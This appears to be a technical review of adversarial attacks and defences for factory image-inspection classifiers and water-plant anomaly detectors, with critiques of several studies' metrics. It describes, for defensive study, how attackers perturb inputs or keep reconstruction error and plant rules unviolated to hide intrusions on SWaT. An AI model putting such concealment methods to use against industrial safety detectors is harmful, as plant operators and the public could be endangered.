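The EU research project STAR worked with products from a Philips factory in Drachten, the Netherlands. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) summarises its tests on the upper part of baby soothers, where a missed defect could harm a child. Standard classifiers labelled 93% to 98% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy fell below 30% under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. A fourth attack, NewtonFool, lowered it only to 84%.

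The researchers then tried four filters that clean a picture before classification. Rounding the brightness values, JPEG compression and smoothing each restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool, while the fourth didn't help. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so a slight further change to the picture can undo the attack. FGSM and PGD use much more of the change they are allowed to make, and the filters failed against both.

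Rožanec and colleagues write that all defences failed against FGSM and PGD, but they also call adversarial training robust. "All" probably refers to the four filters, because they then contrast off-the-shelf defences with adversarial training. They don't report the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy.

*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) describes similar tests at the same factory in more detail. Adversarial training was again the best defence overall, though no defence covered every attack. The images show shaver caps and printed logos instead of soothers, and the paper plots the accuracies in charts without giving the numbers, so it doesn't supply the missing figure.

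In the logo inspection, a printer triggers a camera in a lit box after each print, and the classifier's label determines whether the product continues to assembly or goes to waste. The dataset has 2,700 defect-free logos, 620 interrupted ones and 244 double prints, so a classifier that passed every logo would be 76% accurate. The 592 images of caps are split almost equally among defect-free caps, caps with flow lines and caps with marks.

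Anastasiou and colleagues used ten attacks on a standard classifier to generate altered pictures, which they added to the training set for a new classifier. They then compared the two classifiers on pictures altered in the same way. The new classifier resisted perturbations made for the old one. Resisting attacks computed from its own weights is much harder, as the re-optimised patches for the robot arms showed.

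The perturbation budgets are also very large. PGD could change each pixel by 0.3 of the full range, or about 76 brightness steps, which is probably enough to erase a faint flow line on a cap. Such a budget is easier to justify for the logos, because the researchers first convert each picture to black and white, but they add the perturbation after this conversion. If the machine converted the altered picture again, a black pixel raised to 0.3 would return to black and the attack would fail. An attacker would have to alter the original camera picture enough to push pixels across the threshold, or break into the software between the conversion and the classifier.

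Anastasiou and colleagues assume that an intruder has access to the factory's network. Such an intruder could probably also overwrite the classifier's label or the command to the machine, and no way of training the classifier would prevent that.

The researchers also trained a classifier with six labels instead of three, so that each kind of part had one label for original images and one for attacked images. A machine could stop the line or call an inspector when the classifier chose an "attacked" label. They used one attack per experiment, so the results don't show whether such a classifier recognises attacks it wasn't trained on.

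### Training without defects

A well-run line produces few defective parts to photograph, and a new product has produced none yet. Many inspection systems therefore use an anomaly detector, which trains only on pictures of sound parts. The detector gives each new picture an anomaly score, and the machine ejects the part if the score exceeds a threshold.

An attacker can raise the defect score of a sound part or lower the defect score of a defective one. A training program that has only pictures of sound parts can train the classifier only against the first attack. The second is usually more dangerous, and training against it requires pictures of defects.

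Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, make artificial defects to fill this gap. Their method, COBRA, works as follows:

1. Distort the sound pictures in several severe ways, for example by cutting out and pasting pieces, shuffling tiles, blurring or bending, and train a network to recognise which distortion each picture has.
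2. Use this network's internal features to fit a statistical model of the undistorted pictures. Set a threshold so that only 5% of them count as unusual.
3. Apply at least two randomly chosen distortions to a sound picture. If the result still looks normal to the statistical model, distort it again. Otherwise, keep it as an artificial defect.
4. Train the detector on the sound pictures and artificial defects, using ten PGD steps with a budget of 4/255 to make the loss as high as possible.

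Step 3 removes false defects. A rotated screw, for instance, is still sound, so training the detector to reject it would be a mistake.

The loss in step 4 compares the detector's embeddings of the pictures. Let z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> be the embeddings of two slightly altered versions of the same picture, and z̄ the embedding of its artificial defect. The main term is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\cos(z_1,\,z_2)/\tau}-e^{\cos(z_1,\,\bar z)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(z_1,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

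where τ is a constant and the sum runs over the other pictures in the batch. The term falls when the two versions become more alike and the artificial defect becomes less like them. As printed, the logarithm is undefined once the artificial defect is at least as similar to the picture as its second version is, and the attack pushes towards exactly this situation. An engineer who writes the program from the formula has to guard against that case.

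The main test used MVTec AD, a set of images of 15 products and materials with real defects. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 50%. The attack, PGD with 1,000 steps, ten random starts and a budget of 2/255, altered images of both sound and defective parts.

| Detector | No attack | PGD |
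|---|---|---|
| ReContrast, standard training | 99.5% | 6.1% |
| ZARND, the best earlier robust method in the comparison | 71.6% | 30.1% |
| COBRA without artificial defects | 57.6% | 10.8% |
| COBRA with cut-and-paste defects only | 86.2% | 70.8% |
| COBRA | 89.1% | 75.1% |

The artificial defects make adversarial training possible here, and a simple cut-and-paste method provides most of the benefit. The result was 77.0% under AutoAttack and 74.8% under an adaptive version of it, so it doesn't depend on a weakness of PGD.

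Two of COBRA's results can't be right as reported, because they are higher under attack than without one, and an attacker could always leave the pictures unaltered. The score rises from 60.7% to 84.9% on carpet and from 92.8% to 96.4% on handwritten digits. Swapping the two carpet figures would lower the MVTec average under attack only to 73.5%, so the overall finding would still hold.

When nobody attacks the production line, COBRA performs much worse than ReContrast. It ranks a sound part as more suspect than a defective one in about one pair in nine, compared with one in 200 for ReContrast. On pills, it scores 57.7%, hardly better than guessing. COBRA uses no pretrained network, which may explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison is between COBRA with and without adversarial training. Across ten other image collections, two of them industrial, it averaged 84.1% on unaltered pictures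 with this training and 90.7% without it.

A factory that has collected a few real defects could add some to the artificial ones used for training, and should keep others for testing. Testing on artificial defects would only show that the detector recognises the distortions it trained on.

### Blur, noise and changing light

Most factory cameras face a dirty lens or a failing lamp more often than an attacker. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, measured how such degradation affects a classifier for six kinds of steel defect. At each level, they applied blur, a change of brightness and random noise, each with a probability of 70%. The 270 test pictures gave these results:

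| Degradation | Blur radius | Brightness | Noise, standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | unchanged | 0 | 99.26% |
| Mild | 0.6 pixels | up to ±12% | 15 steps | 87.78% |
| Strong | 1.2 pixels | up to ±24% | 31 steps | 38.52% |
| Strongest | 1.8 pixels | up to ±36% | 46 steps | 33.70% |

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya tested no adversarial attack. In work by Lechner and colleagues, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8 steps made the standard gesture classifier fail on nearly every picture. The two studies used different pictures and networks, but ordinary degradation apparently has to be much larger than an attack to do similar damage, and it can be that large.

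The training pictures included small changes in brightness and contrast but no blur or noise, so adding blur and noise is the first remedy to try. A program could also measure the sharpness and noise of each picture and stop the line when either leaves its normal range. Noise of 46 steps is easy to detect without a neural network.

Changes between production lines are harder to imitate. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection*, trained a detector for circuit boards and entered it in a contest with unfamiliar production conditions. Its score for locating defects was 0.826 on held-out pictures from the training collection and 0.489 in the contest. Randomly perturbing the network's internal features during training raised the overall score only from 0.630 to 0.632, but they measured this on the held-out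 pictures, where the method could help least. Leaving out weight averaging lowered the score to 0.614.

### A rule for accepting, reworking or rejecting a part

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya also propose a rule that turns the label into an action. If the highest class probability is below 0.90, or exceeds the second highest by less than 0.10, the part goes to a human inspector. Otherwise, a fixed table assigns the defect a severity, and the system accepts parts with low-severity defects, sends those with medium-severity defects to rework and rejects those with high-severity defects. Scratches count as low, pitted surfaces as medium and rolled-in scale as high. The collection has no pictures of defect-free steel, so "accept" means that the defect is tolerable.

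The second condition has no effect, because if the highest probability is at least 0.90, the second highest is at most 0.10 and the gap is at least 0.80.

On the unaltered test pictures, the rule automated little of the inspection, sending 237 of 270 parts (88%) to the inspector, including the two that the classifier had mislabelled. The 33 automatic decisions were all correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 89.4%. The classifier had given both wrong labels a probability below 0.60, and a threshold at that value would have sent only 14 parts to the inspector, including both errors. An engineer would have to confirm this threshold on new pictures, because two errors are far too few to set it.

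Sending parts to an inspector when the classifier's probability is low offers little protection against an attacker. Classifiers often assign high probabilities to wrong answers on adversarial inputs, as happened with the digits altered by Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker can also alter inputs to produce low probabilities and overload the inspector with sound parts.

### Plants that report readings instead of pictures

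In the remaining studies, the program's input is a list of sensor and actuator readings from a water plant, such as tank levels, flow rates and the states of pumps and valves, rather than an image. The program raises an alarm but doesn't control the actuators. The studies are still relevant because the methods for computing and using adversarial inputs are largely the same.

Most of the data come from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It records 51 readings every second. In a typical attack, an intruder reports a tank level higher than the real one, so the controller keeps pumping until the tank is empty and the pump may burn out. A detector should notice that the readings are now inconsistent with each other.

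Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, generate training data for such a detector with the saliency-map attack, which changes a few inputs instead of all of them. Let F<sub>j</sub> be the classifier's output for class j, and t the class the attacker wants. Each reading x<sub>i</sub> gets a saliency score:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \;\text{ or }\; \displaystyle\sum_{k\ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\displaystyle\sum_{k\ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i}\Big| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

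A reading gets a high score if raising it makes the target class much more likely and the others less likely. The program raises the highest-scoring reading slightly, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the label changes or it has altered the permitted number of readings. In the four-input ejector example, it would raise only the second reading, by 0.05, while FGSM would have to change all four by 0.021 each.

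An attack that changes few readings suits a plant, because an intruder may control only some of the sensors. Mustafa and colleagues cite a 97% success rate for the attack when it changes about 4% of the inputs, which would be two of SWaT's 51 readings. But the attack does not account for physical limits. A pump is either on or off, and a small step can give it a state in between that the real plant never reports. The program should therefore change actuator states only in whole steps and check that the altered readings are physically possible.

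### What the 95% accuracy means

Mustafa and colleagues started with recordings of SWaT in normal operation and under 36 attacks. They used the attack recording to generate 112,480 adversarial samples, added these to 410,400 normal records and trained three kinds of classifier. They then tested the classifiers on the same attack recording, which has 396,019 normal records and 53,900 attack records. The best classifier was 95% accurate.

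Since 88% of the test records are normal, a classifier that never raises an alarm is 88% accurate. One of the three classifiers, a random forest, never raised one. The best, which used gradient boosting, recognised 34,060 attack records (63%) and raised no false alarms. The third, a decision tree, recognised 31,973 in its best run and 46 in its worst. The reported recall of 0.99 to 1.0 is for normal records, not attacks.

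The test also doesn't show that the classifiers can recognise new attacks. Mustafa and colleagues made the training samples from the same recording as the attack records, using an adversarial attack designed to change as few readings as possible. A sample may therefore match a test record in nearly all 51 readings, although they stress that they never trained directly on the attack records. To test for new attacks, they could have generated samples from 18 of the attacks and tested on the other 18. They would also need a classifier trained on the unaltered records of the first 18 for comparison, because those records might be just as useful.

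The number of attacks detected and the delay before each alarm would also be more useful to an operator than the share of records recognised. The attacks lasted 25 minutes on average, so a detector that misses the first minute and catches the rest still scores well by that measure. One that recognises 63% of all records may have noticed every attack at some point, or missed many of the short ones completely.

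### Detectors that learn only normal operation

Many plant detectors never see an attack in training, for the same reason that inspection systems lack defects. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, study detectors that learn to reproduce the readings of normal operation. The alarm depends on the mean squared difference between the n actual readings x<sub>i</sub> and the reproduced ones x̂<sub>i</sub>:

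$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat x_i - x_i)^2$$

Such a detector reproduces unfamiliar readings poorly, so the reconstruction error e is high during an attack. An intruder can stay hidden by altering the readings so that e falls below the alarm threshold. Erba and colleagues showed in a real plant that an intruder can do this in the time between two measurements.

Adversarial training seems not to apply to these detectors, because it needs altered attack records with the correct label "attack", and the training data contain neither attacks nor labels. The program could still alter normal records to raise e and train the detector to tolerate them, but this protects only against false alarms and may even help an intruder. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a tank level is more than 10 millimetres from its prediction, and normal levels sometimes come close to that limit. Training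 the detector to tolerate normal levels altered by 5 millimetres would raise the limit to 15, so an intruder could falsify the level by 5 millimetres more without causing an alarm.

The argument holds only when attack records are unavailable. COBRA provides artificial defects for images, and a simulator or a test plant such as SWaT can provide attacks on a process. The detector can then be trained as a two-class classifier in the usual training loop. However, it may learn to recognise only the kinds of attack that someone anticipated, whereas a detector trained on normal operation can react to anything unusual.

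### Two water testbeds

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked a detector that predicts the next readings and adds up its prediction errors over time. They used SWaT and WADI, a water distribution testbed with more sensors. On SWaT, changing the sensor readings by 1% lowered the detector's accuracy from 89.4% to 52.4%, and changing both sensor and actuator readings by 10% lowered it to 28.8%.

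SWaT also has 23 fixed rules, one of which requires an inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of the tank level falling to 500 millimetres. These rules caught 88% of the adversarial records, although nobody had designed them to. The researchers then searched for pump and valve states that satisfied the rules. The altered records passed all the rules and still reduced the detector's accuracy to 39.6%.

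As a defence, Jia and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell adversarial records from original ones, and left the detector itself unchanged. So this is not adversarial training in the usual sense, and the study doesn't show how a retrained detector would perform. Half the records in each test were adversarial, which makes 50% the result of guessing. A random forest reached these accuracies on SWaT:

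| Perturbation in training | Test: sensors, 1% | Test: sensors, 10% | Test: all readings, 1% | Test: all readings, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Sensors, 10% | 50% | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| All readings, 1% | 52% | 56% | 100% | 99% |
| All readings, 10% | 50% | 94% | 98% | 100% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that such a defence is hard to build without knowing the attack. The result in the first row is more encouraging, because training on the smallest perturbation was enough for all four tests. A small neural network trained on the same data did less well, scoring 78% when all readings were changed by 1%. On WADI, the random forest was at least 99% accurate in every combination.

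But all four perturbations come from the same attack method, and the researchers didn't attack the second classifier. An intruder who knows about that classifier could include it in the search, as the researchers did with the fixed rules. The records are also one second apart and change slowly, so if the researchers divided them at random, almost every test record had a near-copy in the training set.

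Even an accuracy of 99% would be too low for continuous use. At one record a second, a plant produces 86,400 records a day. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 1% of normal records, it would raise 864 false alarms a day. Requiring several flagged records in a row would probably help little, because errors in slowly changing readings tend to come in clusters.
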